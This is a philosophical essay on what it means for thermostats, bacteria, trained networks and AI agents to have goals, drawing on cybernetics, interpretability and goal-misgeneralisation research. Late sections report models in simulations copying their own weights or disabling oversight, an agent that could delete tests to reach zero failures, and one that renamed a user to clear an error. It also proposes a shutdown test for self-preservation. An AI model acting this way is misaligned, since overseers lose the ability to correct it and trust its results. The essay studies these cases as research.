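This sense of "model" is much more demanding than Conant and Ashby's, but the principle holds only under certain assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets them out for a general version. The source of the disturbances must be unaffected by the controller. The controller must eventually bring the whole system to its target from any starting state. Once the system is there, the controller must run without reacting to what it controls, which rules out a thermostat in a draughty room because it has to keep responding to the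 draughts.

The last assumption is that, once everything has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. But their "model" is a mapping that a theorist finds between two descriptions, so an engineer who opened the controller might not find a separate part that was the model.

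### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. Ashby's own homeostat had no obvious model of the person who kept reversing its connections. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such cases by redefining what it means to have a model. Under this definition, a system has a model if an observer can treat its states as beliefs that change consistently as it acts and senses.

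Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room gains one degree a minute with the heater on and loses one with it off, the temperature rises from 19 to 21 in two minutes, then falls back to 19 in the next two.

We can treat the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and its "off" state as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and left the heater on for a minute would expect it to be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer then shows 21, the thermostat switches off, and we attribute to it the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true but less precise than the reading allows. Virgo and colleagues permit a system to lose information in this way.

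They prove that any system in their framework can be interpreted this way if, given a suitable start, it can stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. This includes systems that regulate themselves, so an animal that keeps its own temperature steady can be treated as having beliefs about its surroundings.

The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes. We therefore learn more from the theorem when the attributed beliefs vary with what happens to the system, as a detective's do with each clue. Virgo and colleagues also emphasise that the observer chooses the system's boundary and its goal, including which states are acceptable and how the system is supposed to stay within them. Their theorem applies to far more regulators than Conant and Ashby's, but only because the model no longer has to be something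 inside the regulator.

### Does the governor represent its speed?

Philosophers argued over the same issue using Watt's governor. In 1995 Tim van Gelder proposed it as an alternative to the computer model of the mind. He imagined a computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Such a device would represent the speed with a number, while Watt's governor does the same job without numbers or separate steps.

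It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. When the spindle turns steadily, the two are related by:

cos θ = g / (l·Ω²)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute.

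Van Gelder replied that the angle of the arms matches the engine's speed only once the governor has settled. If the speed suddenly rises, the arms take time to swing out and may go too far. He also argued that the arms and the engine influence each other continuously, in a way too close and too complicated to describe as one representing the other.

William Bechtel disagreed in 1998, arguing that the speed of a flywheel can't close a valve directly, so the governor needs something that varies with the speed and can also move the valve. The arms stand in for the speed because the valve mechanism uses them in this way. On this view, the delay only makes the representation briefly inaccurate, like a fuel gauge whose needle swings when the car goes round a bend. The arms can also represent the speed while influencing it, just as a speedometer shows a driver's speed and affects how fast she goes.

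Bechtel seems right that the arms carry information that the valve mechanism uses. But he and van Gelder would predict the same behaviour from the same equations, so calling the angle a representation adds little here. If the arms represent anything, it is the engine's current speed. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the arms, the linkage, the valve and the load together, and no single part represents it.

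The governor's task may also be too easy for us to learn much about minds from it. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent, don't exist or have no simple physical feature in common. Raleigh's search for El Dorado was such a task, because El Dorado didn't exist. The governor only has to respond to the engine's speed, which is always there to move its arms.

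### Where a bacterium keeps its reference value

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, so it swims for longer when heading towards more of the attractant. This behaviour is called chemotaxis.

If someone adds aspartate evenly to the water, the bacterium tumbles less for a while and then returns to its resting rate, even though the aspartate is still there. Returning to that rate lets it respond to the next rise, much as our eyes adjust to a bright room so we can see differences within it.

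In a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997, this adjustment depends on small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the cell's receptors. Active receptors make the cell tumble. Attractant lowers their activity, A, and tags raise it. One enzyme, CheR, adds tags at a constant rate r, while another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors, at a rate b·A. With m for the number of tags, a simplified version is:

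dm/dt = r − b·A

The number of tags stops changing only when the activity, A, equals r/b, whatever the concentration of attractant. If r is 2 and b is 10, the resting activity is 0.2. Suppose attractant pushes it down to 0.05. CheR still adds tags at a rate of 2, but CheB now removes them at a rate of only 0.5, so the tags build up and raise the activity until it returns to 0.2. The tags add up the error over time, as Maxwell's governor does, and engineers call this integral feedback.

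In the model, changing the amount of an enzyme moves the resting rate, but the cell still returns to it. If we double r, for example, the activity is 0.4 before the attractant arrives and returns to 0.4 afterwards. Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this prediction in 1999. They altered bacteria to produce different amounts of the chemotaxis proteins and measured how often the cells tumbled before and after adding aspartate. When they varied CheR roughly a hundredfold, the resting rate and recovery time changed greatly, but the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the aspartate was added. If the return had depended on two finely matched effects cancelling out, changing one protein this much should have disrupted it.

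So the reference value is r/b, a ratio between the rates of two reactions. Nothing in the cell stores this ratio for another part to read. The tags are a better candidate for a representation, though of the world rather than the goal, because their number reflects how much attractant there has been recently, and the cell in effect compares that with the current amount.

The reference value also differs from the goal that most observers would attribute to the bacterium. The loop keeps the tumbling rate steady, while the bacterium reaches food through temporary departures from that rate. So we can't always learn what the whole behaviour is for by finding a loop's reference value. The bacterium is goal-directed, since it moves up the gradient from many starting points, but it doesn't seem to need to represent being at the top.

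### General agents and world models

The governor and the bacterium each have a narrow task. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general could arise without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent that can pursue many different goals could do without one.

In this framework, the agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so if δ is 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as a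 perfect agent.

They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change.

Under these assumptions, researchers can work out those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For example, when the mouse on the icy floor tries to go right, it slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. Suppose we offer it a choice between two tasks, each involving 100 attempts to go right from the same square. In the first, it must slip no more than k times, and in the second, more than k times. Its first move shows which task it has chosen. A competent mouse will choose the first task if k is 40 and the second if k is 10. Its choice changes when k is near 25, so we can infer that the chance of slipping is about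 25% without watching it slip or looking inside its head. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

For a transition with true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth when n = 101 and within about 0.006 when n = 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model, in this sense, if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

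Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. A mouse that has to be on the right after one move should try to go right whether its chance of getting there is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't infer that chance from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal. Brooks could therefore be right about many simple creatures and wrong about general agents.

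*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond agents that see everything and always act the same way in the same circumstances. But "contain" is a strong word for what Richens and colleagues prove. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, with the right action listed for every goal and every history, would make the same choices as one that planned, so we could recover the same model from it. The information would be in the table, but no inner state would have to stand for the ice. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether the agent plans with it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, so when a researcher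 reports finding one, we need to know which kind.

The theorem also takes the goal as given. We had to know which tasks we had offered the mouse before we could use its choices to work out the chance of slipping. Other methods can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but they need a model of the environment first. So a proof that a system must model its world leaves open whether it represents its goal.

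### Maps and plans inside trained networks

Another approach is to look inside a network for a state that stands for something, change that state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network they had trained, using only lists of moves, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, which could identify from the first network's internal activity which squares held which colour of disc. When they altered that activity as though a disc had changed colour, the first network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had a model of the world, but not that it had a goal such as winning, which it wasn't trained to do.

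In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. Nobody had built a model or a planning procedure into the network. Using probes on its activity, they could predict which way it would later push boxes from particular squares, and the plans tended to improve when the network had extra time to compute. By editing this activity, they could get it to follow a different route. The network evidently represented its future actions, but those actions were means to getting the boxes onto the targets.

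A language model that writes in rhyme comes closer to representing a goal. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity already included a pattern for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the line ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended with "green". The words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, as we would expect if the pattern had given the model a goal.

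In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues searched directly for a goal inside a network that had learned to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, or groups of related units, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the mouse somewhere else, although their control was only partial.

Mini and colleagues described these channels as representing a goal, but the channels might represent only the location of the cheese. If we convince a driver who wants bread that the bakery has moved to Elm Street, she will drive there, but she will still want bread. Similarly, the altered activity may have made the mouse's network represent cheese where there was none, without changing the mouse's goal.

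### What would show that a system represents its goal

A model of the world and a representation of a goal can exist separately. A road atlas represents the roads without marking any place as the destination. A thermostat's dial sets a target temperature, although the thermostat may have no model of the house.

To find a representation of a goal, researchers would need to change what a system pursues while leaving its information about the world alone. They could train a network to steer a mouse to either cheese or a gem, depending on a signal at the start, and then remove the signal. If editing one pattern of activity sends the mouse to the gem by changing only the goal, a probe should still find that the network registers the cheese and the gem in their true places. If the network now registers the cheese at the gem's location, the edit has changed its information about the world.

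The researchers should then block the corridor to the gem. If the edit changed only a plan, the mouse might give up on the gem and go back to the cheese. If the edit changed the goal, the mouse should look for another way to the gem, including routes it has never taken. They could also hide the gem or leave it out of the maze. A mouse that kept searching would be guided by something other than a signal from the gem, as Raleigh was when he searched for El Dorado.

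A thermostat's dial and the weight in Jenkin's governor would both pass a simple version of this test. Turning the dial, for example, changes the thermostat's target temperature but not what the thermometer reads. We could call the dial and the weight representations of goals, but this would add as little as it does for the governor's arms, since each affects only one activity. The case for calling a state a representation of a goal is much stronger when changing it redirects many activities at once. If Raleigh had decided to look for pearls instead of a golden city, he would have sailed to different places, asked different questions and hired different guides.

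A failed search for a single state that sets the goal would be harder to interpret, because many states might set it together. Mini and colleagues found that the maze network's representations of the cheese were redundant and spread over several channels, so changing any one might have little effect.

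## What follows for attributing goals to AI systems

An AI agent is usually a language model, a network trained to predict text, with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can act, read the result and act again. Suppose someone says that an agent is trying to fix a bug. We can ask which system has this goal, since the agent may be working with a person who keeps correcting it. We can also ask whether the goal is really to fix the bug, because an agent that aimed only to remove the error message might behave in the same way. And if the agent does have the goal, we can ask whether it is the agent's own or only its user's.

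### Bateson's larger circuit

Bateson held that purpose and mind belong to whole circuits. In his essay on alcoholism, he describes a man felling a tree with an axe. The cut left by each stroke guides the next, so the corrections run in a loop from the tree through the man's eyes, brain, muscles and axe, and back to the tree. Bateson attributed the correcting to the whole loop, although we usually say that the man cut down the tree. He also thought it was nonsense to ask whether a blind man's self begins at the handle of his stick, at the tip or halfway up, because any such boundary cuts through the loop that guides his walking.

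Bateson applied the same idea to computers. He was willing to say that a computer that can correct its own temperature with a thermometer and a fan shows mental characteristics in that respect. But he denied that its main work, turning inputs into outputs, is a mental process. In that work, the computer is only an arc of a "larger circuit which always includes a man and an environment".

A chatbot that answers a single question still fits this description, because a person reads the answer and decides what to do next. But a coding agent may run tests, find that 12 fail, change the program, find that 9 fail, and continue for hours before anyone looks. During those hours, feedback runs only through the model, the program and the tests, so the circuit no longer always includes a person. It still includes an environment, because without the test results the model would have no errors to correct.

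Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe such agents in the language of cybernetics. The state of the system is its context, the text that the model works from, which includes its instructions, its past actions and their results. The model is the regulator, and the results are the feedback:

action = model(context)

next context = update(context, action, result)

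This loop can fail even when the result reaches the context, because language models tend to repeat their earlier plan without taking the result into account. Wang and colleagues call this feedback blindness. Engineers reduce it with a harness, which is software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results in a form the model must address before it continues. An agent's ability to correct its errors therefore depends partly on software outside the model, which is a good reason to agree with Bateson that the model alone is only an arc of the loop.

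People usually remain part of a slower loop. In the systems that Miehling and colleagues describe, a person sets the task, answers questions and approves some actions. Whether she belongs to the circuit depends on the period considered. She may do nothing for an afternoon, but if she reads the agent's work every evening and changes its instructions, she helps keep the project on course over the week.

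### Weights, conversations and characters

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), looks inside the AI system for the unit to which goals can be attributed. He avoids the question of whether language models really have beliefs and desires by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the desire. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as calling these states "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map behaves as though it wanted to cover the whole flat.

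One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. Chalmers rejects it because the weights are an abstract pattern, they don't change during a conversation as the thing we are talking to seems to, and they behave very differently in different conversations. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single chip may process many people's conversations at once.

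Another candidate is the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever machines it uses, which Chalmers calls a virtual instance. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares it to the shopping cart on a retail website, which also runs on machines around the world. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the history of the conversation from the one before.

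Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, object that the history leaves out too much. As a language model processes text, it stores some internal results for each word or part of a word and uses them later. By the 101st such unit, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier results, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry something like a plan, such as the rhyme word "rabbit" that Claude 3.5 Haiku had selected before it wrote the line. If the company switched models halfway through the line, the new model would receive the words but not the plan, and might aim for a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models has two successive minds, if it has any.

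Their example works for an unwritten plan, which may end with the virtual instance. But if the first message is "fix the bug", a new model can read it and continue the task, so a goal written in the history can last as long as the thread.

Another candidate for having goals is the character that a model portrays. Congdon's objection to the thread view is that when a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, although the conversation continues. Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are stable enough to matter. When researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, the models also began to express cruel and violent views in unrelated conversations, as though they had taken on an evil character.

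Researchers can partly measure such characters. Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, compared with 8 and 19 in the other two. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to stranger ones. In 2026, Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that tracked which tasks it preferred. When the model played the assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but it was high for phishing when the model played an evil character. So at least some preferences seem to depend on which character the model is playing, even though the same weights can produce both.

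Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among the virtual instance, a character within one conversation, and a character wherever the model portrays it. For goals, we may not need to choose, because different goals can belong to different units. One way to find which unit a goal belongs to is to change part of the system and see whether the system still pursues the goal.

When an agent is fixing a bug, that goal doesn't belong to the weights alone, because the same weights will pursue a different task in another conversation. If a replacement model continues the work, the goal belongs to something that outlasts the model, such as the thread. If we remove the tools, the instruction remains but nothing can act on it, so the goal-directed system is the agent with its tools. If the agent drifts from the task whenever its user stops correcting it, the goal-directed system includes the user. But a tendency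 to be polite in every conversation probably belongs to the character.

It is less clear what to attribute a goal to when many agents act together. If several hundred agents exchange messages while they work on the same problem, we could attribute a goal to each agent or to the group. If the group would stay on course after losing any few of its agents, as a swarm of bees would, that would be a reason to attribute a goal to the group.

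### The coin at the end of the level

Even when we know which system we are talking about, its behaviour may fit several goals, as Taylor complained in 1950. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a clear example when they trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking only the end of the level would have earned the same rewards. More training on such levels could not have favoured one goal over the other.

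When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles, so they had kept their skill at the game but were using it to pursue something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels too, the agents became much better at going for it.

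In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, although keys had been only a means of opening chests during training.

Moving the coin rules out the goal of reaching the coin, but other goals remain possible. An agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level and one whose goal is to go right until a wall stops it will behave identically until they are tested on a level that ends on the left.

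### A score for goal-directedness

The graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024, is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation has three steps:

1. Write the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.
2. For each level of success that a system could have at U, find the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This produces a range of policies from incompetent to perfect.
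3. Choose the policy in this range that best predicts the system's actual decisions, and work out how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

As a formula:

MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is a decision, n is the number of options the system had, and p(D) is the probability that a policy from step 2 gives to that decision in that situation. E means the average over what the system actually does, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

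Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, its average score is:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for getting the cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The MEG would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went towards the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

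We can apply the same formula to a simplified CoinRun, in which the agent starts in the middle and has to choose between left and right. Suppose the agent always goes right, and the end of the level is always on the right. If the coin is always there too, the goals of reaching the end and reaching the coin both score 0.69. If we move the coin to the left in half of the levels, the goal of reaching the end still scores 0.69, but the goal of reaching the coin scores 0. If we move the coin in only one level in ten, the goal of reaching the coin scores 0.37, because the agent still goes towards the coin nine times out of ten. The score for a goal depends on which levels we use to test the agent.

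MEG ignores whether a result is good or bad for the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it, because MEG measures only whether the result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

A more serious limit for our purposes is that MEG compares a goal only with random guessing. A thermostat that makes the right decision every hour for a day scores 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6, far more than the mouse scores for one decision. Yet a simple rule about the temperature predicts the thermostat's behavior as well as the goal does. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues deals with this more directly by estimating whether a system is more likely to be an agent or "just a device".

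MacDermott and colleagues also extend MEG to cases where nobody knows the goal. For example, we might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' tastes without knowing in which direction. The method searches a class of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. Someone has to limit the class, because if it includes goals like "make exactly these moves in these situations", every predictable system will get the highest possible score.

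### Ability and effort

A low score doesn't show whether a system lacks the goal or only the ability to reach it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes their method. They first measured a model's relevant abilities in controlled settings, then worked out the best it could do with those abilities and compared that with its performance on the whole task.

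Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. Separate tests have shown how well it measures, compares and stacks them. If a model with these abilities could build a 20-centimetre tower, random choices would produce 10 centimetres, and the model builds 16, it has achieved 60% of its possible improvement over random choice. It might have fallen short because it stopped measuring too soon. These numbers are illustrative, but Everitt and colleagues used tasks of this kind to test models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts that encouraged them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks.

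These models date from early 2025, so the results may not describe current ones. The distinction between ability and effort is still useful because it lets researchers test whether a model that fails a task was unable to do it or was not fully pursuing it. However, researchers using these tests have to assume that the task is the model's goal. A model that fell short might have been using its full abilities to do something else, such as finishing quickly.

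### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the framework researchers use to model it.

In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none. It can't do better than a mouse that wanders at random, so MEG gives them the same score. In another, a black hole pulls in the mouse whichever way it turns, so we can't tell whether it was heading there. These examples show only that some mazes are useless for finding out what a mouse wants. We can put the mouse in a maze with cheese, just as Langosco and colleagues could move the coin.

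Their argument from detail is stronger. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only something to stop its hunger? Must it have the cheese today? Experiments, such as offering the mouse bread, can settle many of these questions but not all. Still, we can rule out some descriptions without having a complete one. A mouse that ignores bread and crosses the maze for cheddar is not simply after food, even if we never learn whether it prefers mild cheddar to mature.

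Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these methods usually treat one agent as acting in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, which depends on what the other guesses about it. The calculations quickly become too large. This is a problem for AI agents that work alongside people and other agents. But a quantity can be hard to calculate without being subjective, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that lacking a measurement of something isn't evidence that it's absent.

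Finally, they tried to read a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a separate program to identify the task from the weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because there are too many ways to achieve the same goal.

This experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it examples of both and seeing which it sorted correctly. The failure shows that one way of reading the weights doesn't work, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that it may be partly due to the program that did the reading. Researchers have had more success by recording a network's activity while it works, as they did with plans in Sokoban. The networks in this experiment also only sorted data, so it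 is hard to justify saying that they had goals.

The argument shows that a score for goal-directedness means little unless we know which goals, options and surroundings the researchers considered. Others can make the same choices and check the score, so the argument doesn't show that it depends on anyone's opinion. The practical danger is that someone will treat a score from one set of conditions as a permanent fact about the agent, which CoinRun shows can be badly wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather simulate agents acting together and watch how their behaviour develops. This could reveal goals that nobody had thought to test for, although researchers would still have to decide what to look for.

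### Keeping an agent on its task

An agent's goal can also change while it works, which Wang and colleagues call goal drift. If an agent starts with 200 words of instructions and then reads 100,000 words of search results and error messages, the instructions become a tiny part of its context. The agent may start to deal with whatever came up most recently and neglect the original task.

One proposal is to control an AI agent's drift from its goal with two feedback loops, based on Ashby's work on ultrastability. A fast loop keeps the agent on its present goal by repeating the original instructions, maintaining an explicit list of goals and checking whether the agent is about to stray. If these corrections keep failing, a slow loop changes the goal, for example by breaking the task into smaller parts or asking a person what to do.

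This is a reasonable design, but error is harder to measure here than in the older feedback systems to which it is compared. A thermostat can subtract the room's temperature from its setting, but an agent writing a report has no such number for its distance from a good report, so something has to judge whether it is straying. If the same model does the judging, its judgement may drift along with its work. Wang and colleagues are arguing for a research programme and support it mainly by analogy, so we don't yet know how much their two loops would help.

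Even when there is a number to reduce, it may be the wrong one. A coding agent can bring the count of failed tests down to zero by fixing the program or by deleting the tests. Miehling and colleagues mention an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it gave another user that person's name, which removed the error as the agent had registered it. As with the coin and the end of the level, achieving one goal no longer meant achieving the other, and a stronger feedback loop would only have made the agent pursue the wrong one more reliably.

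Feedback also doesn't settle which goal an agent should take up. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that receives three messages at about the same time: a critical warning from a system at work, a message about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning probably comes first, unless the message from the school is that a child has been hurt. Feedback can explain how the assistant keeps to a target once it has one, but not why it took up that target. This is the marathon runner's problem again. An engineer could give each kind of message a weight and have the assistant act on the one with the highest weight, but then the priorities would come from the engineer.

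### Does an AI agent have goals of its own?

Miehling and colleagues say an agent has autonomy in means if it can work out for itself how to reach a given goal, and autonomy in ends if it generates its own goals. Current agents clearly have a good deal of autonomy in means. Whether they have any autonomy in ends depends on what would make a goal an agent's own.

A goal might count as a system's own if nobody else chose it. The agents in CoinRun would then qualify, because the researchers wanted them to get the coin and no one wanted them to run to the end. But they don't seem to have a purpose of their own in the way that Kant thought organisms do, since reaching the end may make no difference to them. This makes them an awkward case for the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purposes.

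Theorists of self-maintenance hold that a system has goals of its own only if its activity helps to keep it in existence. The weights of a language model meet Montévil and Mossio's conditions for a constraint, since they shape each computation and are unchanged by it. But the computations don't produce the weights, repair the chips or generate the electricity. People and other machines do that, so there is no closure of constraints within the agent.

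On this view, AI agents lack the kind of activity by which living things build and repair themselves, and training doesn't supply it. Training changes a network in response to its errors, but the trainers decide what counts as an error, and a network that does badly isn't in danger of falling apart. Companies also keep the models that do well and discard others, which is a little like natural selection, but how something came about doesn't settle whether it maintains itself. Farmers have selected cabbages for centuries, and cabbages still build and repair their own leaves.

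A thing can be kept because it is useful without having purposes of its own, as a bread knife is. A supporter of AI purposes could argue that a useful model maintains itself because it brings in the money that pays for its computers, but by that standard nearly every successful product maintains itself. An agent that bought its own computing power, replaced its broken parts and would stop working if it failed to do so would be a harder case.

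An agent can have a reason to keep running without caring about its own existence, since it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. Miehling and colleagues cite experiments in controlled, simulated settings in which models tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, or to disable a means of oversight that stood in the way of a goal. We could test why an agent tries to stay on by giving it a task that it can complete only by shutting itself down. If it shuts down, it was probably staying on only to complete its tasks.

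If the agent refused, we would have evidence that it pursued its own continuation as an end, perhaps because of an accident of training like the one in CoinRun. It would still not maintain itself as organisms do, since an agent might try hard to stay on without making any of its own parts. Conversely, Deacon's autogen would rebuild itself without trying to do anything. For safety, trying to survive matters more than self-maintenance, because an agent that resists being switched off is dangerous whether or not the goal is its own.

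### Prediction, responsibility and moral status

People have different reasons for asking whether an AI system has a goal. An engineer may want to know what it will do next, a court may want to know who is to blame, and someone else may worry about whether people can wrong the system itself. An answer that helps the engineer may be of little use to the others.

Ferreira's proposal for responsibility doesn't depend on whether an agent's goals are its own. He separates the authority to act for someone from ownership. Suppose a hospital authorises an agent to order supplies, and a software company keeps the agent running. The hospital answers for what the agent does under this authority, while the company has the power to shut it down. If nobody has authorised the agent, responsibility falls on its owner. The proposal doesn't describe the law, but it resembles how we treat dogs. We explain a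 dog's behaviour by what it wants and still expect its owner to pay for the damage it does.

Predicting goals matters here because it affects what people could have foreseen. If tests had shown that an agent went for the end of the level and ignored the coin, its owner could reasonably have been expected to foresee that it would do so again.

Even if attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it will do, the system may not have moral status, which means mattering morally for its own sake, as a child or a dog does. If we assume that an agent in CoinRun wants to reach the end of the level, we can predict that it will jump over a pit and keep trying to get past a wall if we put one up. These predictions could be right even if being stopped isn't bad for the agent in any way. A being can also have moral status without being easy to predict from its goals, since a newborn baby has moral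 status and pursues very few goals.

Moral status would take more than having a goal. As Beckmann and Butlin report, Register argues that an entity needs reasonably coherent desires or values before it can have interests that we could harm. Many people would add that it has to be conscious. Jonathan Birch thinks that if anything about a language model is conscious, the only plausible candidates are the hardware and a single pass through the network, which produces about one word. Neither is the unit that we found most useful for explaining why an agent keeps working on a bug. So the thing that has the goal might not be the thing that has moral status, if anything does.

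Someone could resist the separation by holding both that wanting something is just behaving as the want predicts and that getting what you want is always good for you. Together, these views imply that any agent that reaches its goal is better off, so a thermostat would be slightly better off when the room warms up. Anyone who finds that absurd has to give up one of the views or say how complex a system must be before its goals start to matter.

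The table below compares the five views, each treated as a complete account of purpose, although some can be combined. "Moral status" means what the view implies without further assumptions about what matters morally.

| | Conscious agent | Error correction | Whole circuit | Self-maintenance | Observer's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Serves its owner's purpose and has none of its own | Has a goal, the temperature on its dial | The thermostat, heater and room have the goal together | Has no purpose of its own, because it doesn't maintain itself | Has a goal, but a simple rule predicts it just as well |
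| **Bacterium** | Has no purpose unless it is conscious | Has a goal, because feedback helps it move towards food | The cell and the water around it have the goal together | Has purposes of its own | Has a goal, since "seeking food" predicts where it will go |
| **Current AI agent** | Serves the purposes of its makers and users, unless it is conscious | Has a goal for as long as results correct its actions | The agent, its tools and its surroundings have the goal, often with its user | Has no purposes of its own, because people and other machines maintain it | Has the goals that best predict it in the conditions tested |
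| **Prediction** | Ask what its makers and users want, which failed in CoinRun | Disturb a variable and see whether the system restores it | Study the whole loop as well as the model | Ask what keeps it going, which says little about an AI agent's next action | Compare goals where they predict different actions |
| **Responsibility** | Lies with the conscious agents who set the aim | Remains open, though whoever set the reference value is an obvious candidate | Is hard to assign without a rule about authority or ownership | Remains open, since even a bacterium maintains itself | Remains open, but good predictions show what people could have foreseen |
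| **Moral status** | Is possible for an AI agent only if it is conscious | Doesn't follow from having a goal | Doesn't follow, and it is unclear which unit would have it | Doesn't follow, though an organism at least has something to lose | Doesn't follow from being predictable |
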